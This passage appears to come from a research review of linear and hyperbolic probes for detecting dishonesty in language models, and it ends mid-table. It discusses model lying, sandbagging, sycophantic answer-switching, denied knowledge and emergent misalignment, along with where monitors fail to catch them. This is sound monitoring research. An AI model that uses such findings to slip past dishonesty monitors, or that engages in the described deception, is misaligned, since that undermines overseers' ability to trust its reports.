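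In a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, both probes did better on held-out examples than controls with shuffled nodes, especially in layers 25 to 35. Both also fit better when the model had solved the problem correctly. Deleting the directions the probes used reduced the model's accuracy about as much as deleting the six main directions of variation in its reasoning, so its accuracy apparently depends on this information.

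When transferred to trees with three or four levels, the distance probe still worked well, but the depth probe's scores had a correlation of only 0.2 to 0.3 with the true depth. On maths word problems, where a language model had labeled the hierarchy of reasoning steps, the correlations were 0.29 for distance and 0.49 for depth. A safety monitor reads a single direction, as the depth probe does, so the distance probe's good transfer to deeper trees is less encouraging for monitoring than it may seem.

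Dawes and colleagues also used unsquared distances, which no flat projection can exactly match if any node has three or more neighbours. Squared distances would be a better test of whether a model stores a tree in flat space.

### The four-point test

A structural probe needs a known tree to fit. The four-point test, which comes from the mathematician Mikhael Gromov, needs only the distances. Any four points can form two pairs in three ways. For each pairing, add the two distances within the pairs, and call the three sums L, M and S, from largest to smallest. Then

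δ = (L − M) / 2

On a tree, the two largest sums are always equal, so δ is zero. For the four leaves above, white lies and forged citations are 2 apart, as are withheld warnings and concealed abilities, so this pairing's sum is 2 + 2 = 4. The other two pairings match leaves from different branches, and each has a sum of 4 + 4 = 8. To compare sets of different sizes, researchers divide δ by the diameter, the largest distance in the set.

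δ can be low even when there are no branches. If all four points are equally far apart, the three sums are equal and δ is again zero, so a model that had fully collapsed its subtypes into a regular simplex would pass the test. The difference between M and S distinguishes this case from a branching tree. In the four-leaf tree, (M − S)/2 is 2, the number of edges between fabrication and omission, while in a regular simplex it is 0.

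High dimension causes the same problem, because random points in a space with thousands of dimensions are all nearly the same distance apart. Yang, B B and colleagues (2024), in *Hyperbolic Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models*, measured 2δ divided by the diameter for the token embeddings of four models, which are the vectors a model looks up for each token before its first layer. On four sets of maths problems, the averages ranged from 0.06 to 0.12. They compare these with 0 for a tree and 0.99 for a sphere, and conclude that the embeddings are strongly tree-like.

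But random points would also have a low ratio. By a rough calculation, 100 points drawn from a normal distribution in 4,096 dimensions, the size of LLaMA3-8B's embeddings, would have a ratio of about 0.05. LLaMA3-8B's averages are 0.06 to 0.08. Without a random baseline of the same dimension, the result is not evidence of a hierarchy.

Yang, B B and colleagues also found that embeddings of general words are shorter than those of specific words, as expected if general concepts sit near the centre of a hyperbolic tree. In LLaMA3-8B, the average length was 0.35 for words such as "to" and "is", 0.50 for category words such as "animal" and "fruit", and 0.57 for specific words such as "dog" and "apple". But the general words were much more frequent in the data, so the lengths may reflect frequency instead of position in a hierarchy.

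*HELM* (2025) uses a different measure, Ricci curvature, and reports negative curvature in token embeddings. According to *HPS*, a software project on GitHub that compares hyperbolic and linear safety probes, neither δ nor a common version of Ricci curvature is reliable in spaces as large as a language model's. The project recommends measuring how much an embedding distorts the distances and comparing the result with that for random data of the same dimension.

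### Checking the Hyperbolicity Atlas

*A Hyperbolicity Atlas of Large Language Model Hidden States* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of tree-like distances in the layers after the token embeddings. It covers ten models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and uses 2,748 prompts on maths, code, common sense and truthfulness. It reports one measurement per prompt and layer for each model, 818,904 in total.

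The Atlas divides δ by the largest ordinary distance between two tokens' activations, but the values it reports are impossible under that definition. This casts doubt on its conclusion that middle layers are the least tree-like and that distances become more tree-like near the output. If that conclusion were correct, it would be a problem for monitors that read the middle layers.

Call the two distances in the largest pairing u and v, and those in the other pairings x, y and z, w. Ptolemy's inequality holds for any four points in flat space:

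uv ≤ xy + zw

Neither of the other pairings adds up to more than M. Two numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal, so xy and zw are each at most M²/4, and uv is at most M²/2. If u and v both equal the diameter D, then L is 2D and M is at least √2 D. Hence

δ ≤ (2 − √2) D / 2 ≈ 0.293 D

Making u or v shorter cannot raise this limit. *Scaled Gromov four-point condition for network graph curvature computation* (Jonckheere, Lohsoonthorn and Ariaei, 2011) shows that a square reaches the limit. A square with sides of length 1 has L = 2.83, M = 2 and a diameter of 1.41, which gives 0.293.

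The ratio can exceed 0.293 for other kinds of distance. For example, four evenly spaced points on a circle have a ratio of 0.5 if we measure distances around the circle. This is the highest possible ratio for distances that obey the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour is never shorter than the direct route.

| Case | δ divided by diameter |
|---|---|
| Any tree | 0 |
| Maximum in flat space | 0.293 |
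| Maximum for any distances | 0.5 |
| Atlas, final layers of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters | 0.405–0.694 |
| Atlas, middle layers of Qwen2.5-7B | 0.995–0.996 |

The Atlas figures are medians for different models and sets of prompts. Even the lowest median in the paper's tables, 0.310, exceeds the flat limit of 0.293. The paper's definitions and stated limitations don't explain this, and neither would a missing factor of two, because doubling the limit gives only 0.586. The paper also reports a difference of 0.308 between two models after rescaling all activations to the same length, although both values should lie between 0 and 0.293.

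The comparisons may still reflect real differences, since the same procedure produced all the scores. For example, a Qwen model specialised in code scored lower than the general version on each of 50 coding prompts. But until someone identifies what the score measures, we can't conclude that the coding model's activations are more tree-like.

The ranking of layers could even be backwards. Many language models give the first token of a prompt an enormous activation in their middle layers. The other tokens are then close together by comparison, and all about equally far from the first one. A correct calculation would then give a ratio near 0 only because one token is an outlier. Anyone who repeats the test should therefore run it with and without the first token. The Atlas is a reason to examine layers separately, but not to think that middle layers lack hierarchy. Sakata and colleagues found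 hierarchical information there by other means.

### What curvature would mean for a probe

Suppose that a model did store concepts in hyperbolic space. Whether a linear probe could separate them would depend on the coordinates. The hyperboloid model describes each point of an n-dimensional hyperbolic space by n + 1 numbers that satisfy

x₀² = 1 + x₁² + … + x_n²  with x₀ > 0

The extra coordinate x₀ grows with distance from the centre, and equals cosh r at distance r. The hyperbolic equivalent of a plane is the set of points where

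w₀x₀ + w₁x₁ + … + w_n x_n = 0

The left side is a linear probe's score. Dividing the other coordinates by x₀ gives Klein coordinates, in which the same surface is an ordinary plane with a threshold. A linear probe on either set of coordinates can therefore have any hyperbolic plane as its boundary. In the coordinates used for Poincaré embeddings, most of these surfaces are curved, so a linear probe can only approximate them.

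Curvature distorts averages more, and so has more effect on difference-of-means probes. If one point is at the centre and another is at distance 6 from it, their true midpoint is at distance 3. In hyperboloid coordinates, averaging x₁ gives a point at distance 5.3, because coordinates grow exponentially and the outer point dominates. In Klein coordinates, which crowd distant points together near the edge, the average is at distance 0.55. If specific kinds of lie lay further out than general ones, a difference-of-means probe on hyperboloid coordinates would mostly reflect the specific kinds. Logistic regression would be less affected, because it doesn't rely on averages.

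Cosines measured from the centre are also misleading. Two points at distance 6 from the centre and 10 degrees apart have a cosine of 0.985, but the hyperbolic distance between them is 7.1, more than half the distance between points on opposite sides of the centre. Two subtypes could therefore have a cosine near 1 and still be far apart.

### Safety classifiers in hyperbolic space

Researchers have built several safety classifiers in hyperbolic space, mostly for images and image prompts, and none for dishonesty. *Hyperbolic Safety-Aware Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes HySAC, a version of OpenAI's CLIP model, which places images and captions in a shared space. HySAC is trained to place safe content near the centre of hyperbolic space and unsafe content further out, so it doesn't show that CLIP already had this geometry.

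One test gives the model an unsafe caption or image and checks whether its first result is the matching safe item. The paper reports results on this test for flat and hyperbolic versions of both HySAC and an earlier method, Safe-CLIP.

| Training method | Space | Unsafe caption to safe image | Unsafe image to safe caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe-CLIP | Flat | 8.0% | 19.1% |
| Safe-CLIP | Hyperbolic | 5.1% | 9.8% |
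| HySAC | Flat | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| HySAC | Hyperbolic | 30.5% | 42.1% |

Hyperbolic space helped HySAC a lot but made Safe-CLIP worse, so curvature alone is not an advantage. The flat version of HySAC was also worse at matching safe captions to safe images, with 32.8% correct compared with 49.8% for the hyperbolic version. It kept the hyperbolic version's settings, which may not have suited flat space.

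As a detector, HySAC did worse than a flat classifier built on CLIP. On 237 safe and 205 unsafe images, HySAC wrongly flagged 16.5% of the safe images and missed 6.8% of the unsafe ones, while the flat classifier wrongly flagged 0.1% and missed 11.0%. With a stricter threshold, HySAC wrongly flagged 3.6% and missed 23.1%, so both of its error rates were higher than the flat classifier's. The paper reports accuracies of 78.9% for HySAC and 76.9% for the flat classifier, but its error rates imply about 88% and 95%. The two classifiers also had different training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of geometry either.

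In *Harnessing Hyperbolic Geometry for Harmful Prompt Detection and Sanitization*, Maljkovic, Briglia and colleagues (2026) built a detector called HyPE on HySAC's text encoder. HyPE learns one number, a radius that encloses most harmless prompts, and flags every prompt outside it. Distance from the centre determines the hyperboloid coordinate x₀, so this rule is equivalent to a linear probe on x₀ alone.

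HyPE had an F1 of 0.98 on the main test set, compared with 0.75 for the best of five other detectors. Although HyPE fits its radius only to harmless prompts, its encoder had already learned to separate safe from unsafe examples in the same dataset. On 340 harmful prompts from another source, HyPE caught 66% and the best of the other detectors caught 65%. However, that detector also flagged 39% of ordinary image captions, compared with 1% for HyPE.

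The paper's own flat baseline is less informative because the comparison changes the encoder as well as the geometry. The baseline applies the same kind of rule to ordinary CLIP, which lacks HySAC's safety training. Its reported figures are also inconsistent. A precision of 0.08 and a recall of 0.96 give an F1 of about 0.15, not the 0.66 in the paper. A precision of 0.50 would give an F1 of 0.66, and a detector that flagged nearly every prompt would have about that precision on this evenly split test set.

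*HPS* is the most relevant comparison for a monitor because it uses activations from a language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and some of its tests change only the geometry. In one test, two probes were identical except that one also received the hyperboloid coordinate x₀, and they detected harmful prompts equally well. A plain linear probe detected harm better than the main hyperbolic probe, and strong curvature made detection worse.

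Curvature did help with another task, ranking prompts so that those from the same category of harm came first. The hyperbolic and flat versions each learned one reference point per category and differed only in how they measured distance. The result also held when the categories were academic subjects instead of harms. But for assigning each prompt to one of 14 categories, hyperbolic distance did no better than flat distance, or did worse. For a dishonesty monitor, these results support using a linear probe to flag responses. Hyperbolic distance might be worth trying afterwards, to help a reviewer find flagged responses that resemble one another.

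## Measuring how kinds of dishonesty are arranged in a model

Anyone who wants one probe for several kinds of dishonesty needs to know how much those kinds share in the model they are monitoring. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, describe the most complete procedure for finding out. They conclude that directions of every degree of generality coexist in the same model. Some directions separate lies from honest statements in every dataset, some in several datasets and some in only one. The procedure has five steps:

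1. Build a dataset for each kind of dishonesty, with honest and dishonest examples that are otherwise as similar as possible.
2. Train a linear probe on each dataset.
3. Test every probe on every dataset and record the AUROCs in a transfer table.
4. Compare the probes' directions.
5. Erase some directions from the activations, then train and test again.

### The datasets

| Dataset | Who supplied the replies | What counts as dishonest |
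|---|---|---|
| Definitional, empirical, logical and fictional truth | The experimenters | A false statement, such as "Humans have 24 pairs of chromosomes" |
| Ethical truth | The experimenters | A wrong verdict on whether an action is acceptable |
| Sycophantic lying | The model | Giving up its own answer for the user's |
| Expectation-inverted lying | The experimenters | A true statement after an instruction to be dishonest |
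| Role-play, insider trading and sandbagging | The model | Deceiving in order to reach a goal |

Four of the five truth types have about 1,200 statements each, and ethical truth has 4,000. Because the experimenters, rather than the model, chose these statements, a probe trained on them learns to detect falsehood, which is not quite the same as a decision to deceive.

The sycophancy dataset is the most carefully matched. Ying and colleagues first asked the model multiple-choice science questions with no context, to find out what it believed. They then asked again, adding the biography of an expert who favoured a particular answer. If that answer differed from the model's and the model switched to it, the reply counted as a lie. In the matching honest example, the same expert favoured the model's original answer. The model agrees with the expert in both cases, so a probe cannot distinguish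 them by detecting agreement. Llama-3.3-70B switched only 8.5% of the time.

The expectation-inverted dataset is more debatable. Its prompts tell the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, and it labels a true statement as the lie because it isn't what the user asked for. A true statement would not normally count as deception under Shi and colleagues' definition, which requires a false belief in the audience. The ten datasets also leave much of the tree of dishonesty uncovered, and none isolates omission or pragmatic distortion.

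### The transfer table

The main experiments used logistic regression on activations from layer 33 of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, averaged over the tokens of each reply. Ying and colleagues chose the layer and method that transferred best among the truth types, which slightly favours the results for those types in the table. Every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on new examples of the kind it was trained on.

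| Trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Definitional truth | Empirical truth | 0.99 |
| Any truth type | Sycophantic or expectation-inverted lying | About 0.55 |
| Sycophantic lying | Definitional truth | 0.60 |
| Expectation-inverted lying | Truth types | About 0.28 |
| All kinds together | Each kind | About as good as the best single-kind probe |

The truth types also transferred well to some of the goal-directed lies. Llama-3.1-8B showed a similar pattern.

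The AUROC of 0.28 results partly from the labels. In the expectation-inverted data, the "lies" are true statements, so the probe learns to flag true statements and still does so on ordinary data. If it had learned only this, it would score close to 0 on the truth types, so it probably also learned something like whether the reply follows the instruction.

These opposite labels make the success of joint training more surprising. A false statement is dishonest in the ordinary data and honest in the inverted data, so the label is the XOR of truth and instruction. One linear probe can handle both datasets only if the difference between true and false statements reverses along the probe's direction when the instruction changes. Llama-3.3-70B apparently represents this combination of truth and instruction.

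### Comparing directions by the scores they produce

The obvious way to compare two probes is to take the cosine between their weight vectors. Across pairs of datasets, this cosine explained 56% of the variation in transfer (an R² of 0.56). Another measure, Mahalanobis cosine similarity, explained 98%. Its formula is

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = (w_A · Σ w_B) / (√(w_A · Σ w_A) × √(w_B · Σ w_B))

Here w_A is the probe being tested, w_B is a probe trained on the target dataset, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the target dataset's activations. The numerator is the covariance of the two probes' scores, and the denominator is the product of their standard deviations, so the expression is the correlation between those scores on the target data.

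Suppose that w_A = (1, 1) and w_B = (1, −1). These vectors are at right angles, so their ordinary cosine is 0. If the first entry of the activations has a standard deviation of 10 and the second, independent of it, has a standard deviation of 1, the Mahalanobis cosine is

(100 − 1) / (100 + 1) = 0.98

The two probes rank examples almost identically because their weights differ only on an entry that hardly varies. Something similar happens in Llama-3.3-70B, where Ying and colleagues estimate that their data vary along fewer than 100 effective dimensions out of 8,192. The ordinary cosine therefore mostly compares weights that have little effect on the scores.

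Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, explain why the measure tracks AUROC so closely. Choose units in which a probe's scores have a standard deviation of 1 among lies and among honest replies, and let the two averages be s apart. If both sets of scores follow a normal distribution,

AUROC = Φ(s/√2)

Now suppose that w_B separates the target data so well that its score amounts to the label. The Mahalanobis cosine is then the correlation between w_A's score and the label. With equal numbers of lies and honest replies, the averages lie s/2 on either side of the overall mean, which raises the total variance of the score to 1 + s²/4. The correlation is therefore

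(s/2) / √(1 + s²/4) = s / √(4 + s²)

| Separation s | Mahalanobis cosine | AUROC | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.45 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

The last column is 0.5 plus the Mahalanobis cosine divided by √π. Both quantities level off at similar rates as s grows, so plotting one against the other gives almost a straight line.

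The relationship held for three models, several layers and 24 datasets, including some on gender and general language tasks. R² was at least 0.93 in every condition, compared with 0.06 to 0.72 for the ordinary cosine. The relationship was weaker for difference-of-means probes, with an R² of 0.79.

The Mahalanobis cosine explains transfer well but is not very useful for predicting it, because computing it requires labeled examples of the target kind of dishonesty and a probe trained on them. Anyone who has those examples can measure transfer directly. *The Geometry of Lies* makes the related point that when the target probe is nearly perfect, the measure is close to the tested detector's effect size.

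The result does mean that low ordinary cosines alone can't establish that two kinds of truth, or two kinds of lie, are separate in a model, though they are commonly used to argue this. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) compared directions for correct answers on three sets of questions in five models. No pair of directions had a cosine above 0.31, and the paper concludes that the directions occupy nearly independent subspaces. But in the two-entry example, directions with an ordinary cosine of 0 could give almost identical scores.

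### Erasing directions and testing again

Ying and colleagues looked for general and specific directions using concept erasure, which removes the information that a linear probe could use to detect a concept. Their first method extends that of Boxo and colleagues, who repeatedly fitted and deleted probes.

In the first stage, they trained each probe on all kinds of dishonesty together. This produced a series of perpendicular general directions. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 0.85 on logical truth to 1.00 on insider trading. They then removed directions shared by only some of the kinds. In the second stage, they trained probes on one kind at a time, using what was left of the activations. These probes were still accurate on their own kind but close to chance on most others.

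The second stage found directions that work for definitional truth or empirical truth but not both, even though a probe for definitional truth transfers almost perfectly to empirical truth. Ordinary training would have missed these directions because it can produce any mixture of general and specific directions that separates the training examples.

The second method, LEACE, makes one concept undetectable to linear probes while changing the activations as little as possible. Ying and colleagues erased one truth type at a time and retrained the probes. Probes for the other types still worked perfectly on their own data, but they now transferred to some types and failed completely on others. Which transfers failed depended on both the erased type and the training type.

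The pattern is too uneven to come from a single shared direction plus one private direction per kind. When Ying and colleagues fitted a model of overlapping subspaces to the results, it assigned most of the capacity to subspaces shared by three to six kinds. The fit includes a penalty that favours a small number of subspaces, so the exact allocation is less certain than the partial overlap. Because the overlap is partial, a monitor trained on white lies could detect forged citations well, but that would be little evidence that it could detect withheld warnings.

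### Steering and the effect of chat training

The general directions were poor at steering. Ying and colleagues added directions to Llama-3.1-8B's activations while it processed 1,024 factual questions, and measured the log odds of the correct answer against a wrong answer of the same type. The specific directions raised the log odds by 0.05 on average, and the general direction lowered them by 0.07, which changes the odds by only about 5% and 7%. The questions were also purely factual, which suits directions fitted on factual statements, and the direction specific to sycophancy did even worse than the general one. The experiment is little reason to avoid general directions in a monitor, which only has to read activations.

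A base model has learned only to predict text, while a chat model has been trained further to act as an assistant. Probes trained on the truth types detected sycophantic lying with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions of both Llama 70B and 8B, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. The figure for the 70B chat model is higher than the 0.55 in the transfer table because this comparison used stronger regularisation, a larger penalty on the probe's weights. In the Qwen models, the drop from base to chat appeared only with the stronger penalty.

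Ying and colleagues suggest that this change in geometry may explain why chat models are more sycophantic than base models. Their only evidence is that the two changes occur together. Whether or not they are right, a transfer table describes only one version of a model, and further training can make a probe worse at detecting the kind of dishonesty that the training encourages.

### Directions built without examples of lies

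*The Geometry of Lies* tries to avoid probes that rely on the details of one dataset. It does this by asking the model to play characters instead of by collecting lies. It starts from an existing set of roles that includes eight deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and seven honest ones, such as a whistleblower. The model's average activation when playing the deceptive characters minus its average when playing the honest ones gives a persona direction.

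Every deceptive character in the original set lies by controlling what to disclose, and none pretends not to know something. The paper therefore adds four characters who deny knowledge they have and six honest counterparts. Each character answers the same 30 questions under five versions of its instructions, and another language model discards replies that don't fit the role.

A second direction is meant to capture lies about what the model knows. Claude Opus, an AI assistant, wrote 60 questions that the model can answer and 60 that nobody can, such as questions about unrecorded details of real places. The experimenters then inserted the same denials, such as "I do not know the answer," after every question. The knowledge direction is the difference between the two groups' average activations. The wording of the denials cannot explain this difference, because it is the same in both groups.

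The test was Liars' Bench, a collection of lies that models produced themselves. In its hardest dataset, the model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question, although other tests have shown that it does know. The table gives AUROCs for layer 40 of Llama-3.3-70B. The last column covers only the 78 lies and 112 honest replies with identical wording.

| Detector | Average of five datasets | Denied knowledge | Denied knowledge, same wording |
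|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe trained on honest and deceptive instructions | 0.778 | 0.936 | 0.779 |
| Original persona direction | 0.798 | 0.593 | 0.715 |
| Extended persona direction | 0.899 | 0.912 | 0.721 |
| Knowledge direction | 0.825 | 0.865 | 0.793 |
| Extended persona plus knowledge | 0.906 | 0.909 | 0.787 |

The extended persona direction averages much better than the trained probe, although it uses no labeled lies. This is good evidence that several kinds of lie share something with deceptive role-play. But its success on denied knowledge came mostly from detecting denials. A direction built from the ten new characters alone flagged 88% of the lies and 95% of the honest denials. When the wording was held fixed, the extended direction scored 0.721, within the range of random directions, which reached 0.733.

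The knowledge direction exceeded that range in Llama and in a Mistral model (0.840, against 0.755 for random directions), but only slightly in Qwen2.5-72B (0.602 against 0.584). It did not exceed it in Gemma-3-27B, though that test included only 34 lies. The lies and the honest denials followed different questions, so even the positive results might partly reflect the questions.

The persona direction also failed in Qwen2.5-72B, averaging 0.441. This seemed to be because Qwen had stayed in character in only 28% of its replies. New instructions raised that share to 69%, but the direction still transferred worse than ordinary probes, and the reason is unknown. Evidently, how lies are arranged in one model doesn't reliably predict how they are arranged in another.

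A direction that contrasts sycophantic characters, such as a flatterer, with blunt ones complicates the link between these directions and deception. It uses no deceptive characters, yet it transferred at 0.936 once the comparison left out denied knowledge, slightly better than the extended direction's 0.917. Sycophantic role-play is thus close to several kinds of lie in Llama, even though Ying and colleagues found sycophantic lying far from false statements in the same model. A single label such as "sycophancy" can hide the difference between a yes-man's manner and a decision to abandon a correct answer.

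Detection was also unreliable despite the good averages. With thresholds that flagged 1% of each dataset's honest replies, the extended direction caught 47% of the lies and the combined detector caught 38%.

### Shared directions for misalignment

Research on a broader trait, emergent misalignment, gives stronger evidence that a model can use one internal structure for many kinds of bad behaviour. Emergent misalignment occurs when a model fine-tuned (trained further) on narrow harmful data, such as insecure code, starts giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) compares the internal features of OpenAI's GPT-4o before and after such training to find the cause.

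One feature, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" feature, responds to quotations from morally questionable characters and perfectly separated the misaligned versions from the aligned ones. Adding its direction to the original model produced misalignment, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed the misalignment. Adding the direction increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, which a feature for sarcasm and satire could produce. A general detector of misalignment could therefore miss false statements. The perfect separation was between whole models, using averages over 44 prompts, which is much easier than judging a single reply.

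*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) found a structure shared across topics in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful training. In a method similar to Apollo Research's, the model reads the same reply under instructions that describe the speaker as reckless or as careful, and the experimenter records the difference in activations. For each of four topics, Nadaf kept the four main directions of difference. The resulting subspaces had an overlap of 0.51, compared with 1 for identical subspaces and 0.0008 for random ones.

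Formal and casual styles overlapped even more across topics, at 0.80, so high overlap is not enough evidence on its own. But the persona structure lay mostly outside the style structure, and Nadaf also tested how the persona structure affects misalignment. Without intervention, harmful fine-tuning made 27.7% of answers misaligned. Removing the persona subspace from the activations throughout training reduced this to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same size left it at 27.5%. Adding the persona subspace to the original model made as many as 45.4% of answers misaligned.

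This is strong causal evidence for a shared structure, but it comes from only one model, and the structure has several dimensions. The intervention was also not selective, since it kept the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour too. Removing the subspace after training eliminated only about a third of the misalignment, so the trained model apparently had other mechanisms that produced it.

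*The Assistant Axis* (2026) computes a direction by subtracting the average activation of role-playing characters from that of the model's default assistant. In three models, this direction closely matches the main one along which characters differ. In Qwen 3 32B, traits such as "transparent" lie towards the assistant's end and traits such as "subversive" lie towards the other. A persona direction for dishonesty could therefore partly measure how far a model has departed from its usual character. Nadaf's subspace overlapped with an assistant direction, but removing the overlap did not change the result of the training experiment.

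Misalignment directions are also shared across only some kinds of training data. In 2025 Anna Soligo and colleagues reported that models misaligned by different datasets had very similar misalignment directions, with cosines mostly above 0.8. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, tested a wider range of data. In the model Olmo-3.1-32B, the directions from bad medical and bad financial advice had a cosine of 0.77, but those from medical advice and insecure code had a cosine of −0.04. Format accounted for part of the difference. In a Qwen model, rewriting the medical advice as code without changing its content produced a direction that had a cosine of only 0.46 with the original.

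These are ordinary cosines and have the weakness described above, but an intervention supports the same conclusion. The Olmo model trained on medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. Deleting its own misalignment direction reduced this to 1.3%, while deleting the direction from insecure code raised it to 15.3%. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) also reports that misalignment directions are specific to each dataset, with no single "evilness" vector.

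Misaligned models may share other parts of the mechanism even where their directions differ. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) compared three misaligned versions of a small Qwen model and found that three of the five most important attention heads, which move information between tokens, were in the same locations in every version. The most useful lesson for measuring kinds of dishonesty comes from the rewritten medical advice. If fabrications are in one format and omissions in another, their directions may differ because of the format alone.

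### What transfer and joint training can establish

Ying and colleagues warn that when a probe trained on one kind of dishonesty fails on another, the two may still have a direction in common. Many directions fit the training data, and the probe may have relied on a component specific to the first kind even though a shared one was available.

*Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) reports an extreme case of failed transfer. On a dataset of lies about denied knowledge, a logistic regression probe on a Mistral model had an AUROC of 0.14, while a probe trained on examples from that dataset reached 0.94. The second probe had an advantage, because it read the activations after a follow-up question asking the model whether it had been deceptive. Even so, the lies were clearly detectable, and the first probe had learned the wrong direction for them.

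In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) reach the conclusion stated in the title, which Ying and colleagues reject. They trained probes to predict whether a model's answers were correct, using seven datasets that ranged from trivia to arithmetic. The probes transferred poorly between dissimilar datasets. A probe trained on six datasets did much worse on the seventh than a probe trained on the seventh itself, and so did the best weighted combination of the six separate probes.

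Those results raise serious doubts about transfer, but they don't rule out a shared direction. A probe trained on the target dataset can use that dataset's specific component as well as any shared one, so it should outperform one trained on other datasets even when a shared component exists, as happens in the toy model of transfer. If there were a shared component, a probe would score above chance on the dataset left out of its training, after controls for topic and format. The labels also record correctness rather than honesty, and a wrong answer is often an honest mistake.

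Inferring a shared direction from successful joint training is equally unsafe. Even if the kinds of dishonesty share nothing, a joint probe can add up the directions specific to each, as with the corners of a simplex. Replies with a kind of dishonesty left out of the training data could then score no higher than honest replies.

Ying and colleagues' joint probe may be partly such a patchwork, as they suggest when trying to explain why the general direction steers badly. The strong transfer between truth types is better evidence of sharing, because each of those probes was trained on only one type. Azizian and colleagues found that one probe trained on all seven of their datasets performed about as well as the sum of seven separate probes, which is what a patchwork would produce.

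A better test is to leave out each kind in turn, train on the others and measure the AUROC on the missing kind. *The Geometry of Lies* did this with six datasets on Llama-3.3-70B. The probes averaged 0.915 excluding denied knowledge and 0.850 including it, so the average depended on which kinds were tested. More varied training material did not reliably help. A persona direction built from 150 questions in ten families averaged 0.881, while one built from the best single family reached 0.911.

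Leaving out whole branches of the tree is a harder test than leaving out single subtypes. If the training data lacks white lies but includes forged citations, a probe can still learn whatever fabrications have in common. Removing every fabrication prevents this, and better resembles using a monitor on a kind of dishonesty its developers did not anticipate.

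## Choosing between one general probe and several specific ones

Specific probes beat a general probe on the kinds of dishonesty they target if those kinds differ enough from one another. But every extra probe can raise false alarms, so each needs a stricter threshold. A set of specific probes is also usually worse at catching a kind of dishonesty that nobody listed. The choice depends on how much a given model's representations of the different kinds overlap and on how complete the list is.

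### The case for matched probes

Natarajan and colleagues argue for specific probes. They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B with Apollo Research's recipe, varying the pair of honest and deceptive instructions, the facts used as replies, the tokens and the layer. The choice of instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, the layer 2.7%, the facts 2.5% and the tokens 0.6%. The instruction pair explained 71.0% in Llama-3.3-70B.

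Some of the 70.6% of the variance may come from the wording of the instructions rather than from differences between kinds of deception. For example, the "counterfeit" instruction asks for fake sources or evidence, and the "forgery" instruction asks for fabricated details or evidence, which is nearly the same lie. Yet when Natarajan and colleagues grouped the probes by how closely their scores correlated, forgery was grouped with white lies and evasion, while counterfeit was in a group of its own.

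The main comparison used 23 pairs of instructions written by Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sixteen of the pairs target kinds of deception from a 1991 taxonomy, and the other seven are controls for harmless behaviour such as joking. Five of the ten test sets come from MASK, a benchmark that gives models reasons to lie.

| Test set | Apollo's instructions | Best specific probe |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing the user of a falsehood | 0.984 | 0.985 |
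| MASK, disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| MASK, repeating a lie when challenged | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Sandbagging | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| MASK, lies about known facts | 0.374 | 0.697 |
| Average of all ten | 0.689 | 0.797 |

The best single probe, chosen on 150 examples from three of the test sets, averaged 0.721. Replacing Apollo's instructions with the best general choice gains 0.032, while matching the probe to the test set gains 0.108.

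However, a monitor could not achieve the 0.797 in use, because Natarajan and colleagues used the test labels to pick the best specific probe for each test set. Picking the highest of several noisy results also exaggerates the gain. The smallest test set has 27 lies and 27 honest replies, so an AUROC near 0.7 has a standard error of about 0.07. If 16 probes were equally good and their errors independent, the highest score on that set would be about 0.13 too high. The real exaggeration is probably much smaller, because the probes' errors are correlated and most of the test sets are larger.

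Natarajan and colleagues chose the best probe on half of each test set and ranked all the probes on the other half. The chosen probe came first 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance, so the differences between probes are not just noise. But choosing a probe this way requires labeled lies of the right kind, and anyone who has them can do better by training a probe on them. For nine of the ten test sets, probes trained on part of the set had an AUROC of at least 0.993 on the rest.

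Natarajan and colleagues used synthetic data to test whether one can choose the right probe in advance. For each of the 16 kinds of deception, they generated scenarios that told the model to deceive in that way or to be honest. The matched probe ranked in the top three for 8 of the 16 kinds, compared with about 3 kinds expected by chance, and it beat the probe with Apollo's instructions for 12. This is moderate evidence that matching works, though the test favoured matching because the same taxonomy supplied both the training instructions and the scenarios. Many of the unmatched probes also did well on evasion, hoaxes and forgery, which suggests a shared signal.

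The study does not compare specific probes with one trained on all the kinds together, because even its best single probe was trained on one pair of instructions. Cooney, Africa and Irving of the UK's AI Security Institute came closer in *Did you lie?* (2026). They trained a probe on Natarajan and colleagues' more varied data and tested it on 31 models that had been told to lie about trivia. Its median balanced accuracy (the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies passed) was 0.81, compared with 0.84 for the original Apollo recipe. The varied data raised balanced accuracy from 0.84 to 0.92 for one Qwen model and lowered it from 0.95 to 0.82 for another. Training on more kinds of deception evidently does not guarantee a better general probe.

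### Liars' Bench

Kieron Kretschmar and colleagues released Liars' Bench in 2025 to test detectors on lies that differ in topic and in the model's reason for lying. The table describes six of its settings. The AUROCs come from Moustafa and colleagues, who tested a linear probe on four of them at two depths in a Mistral model.

| Setting | The lie | Why the model lies | AUROC, early layer | AUROC, later layer |
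|---|---|---|---|---|
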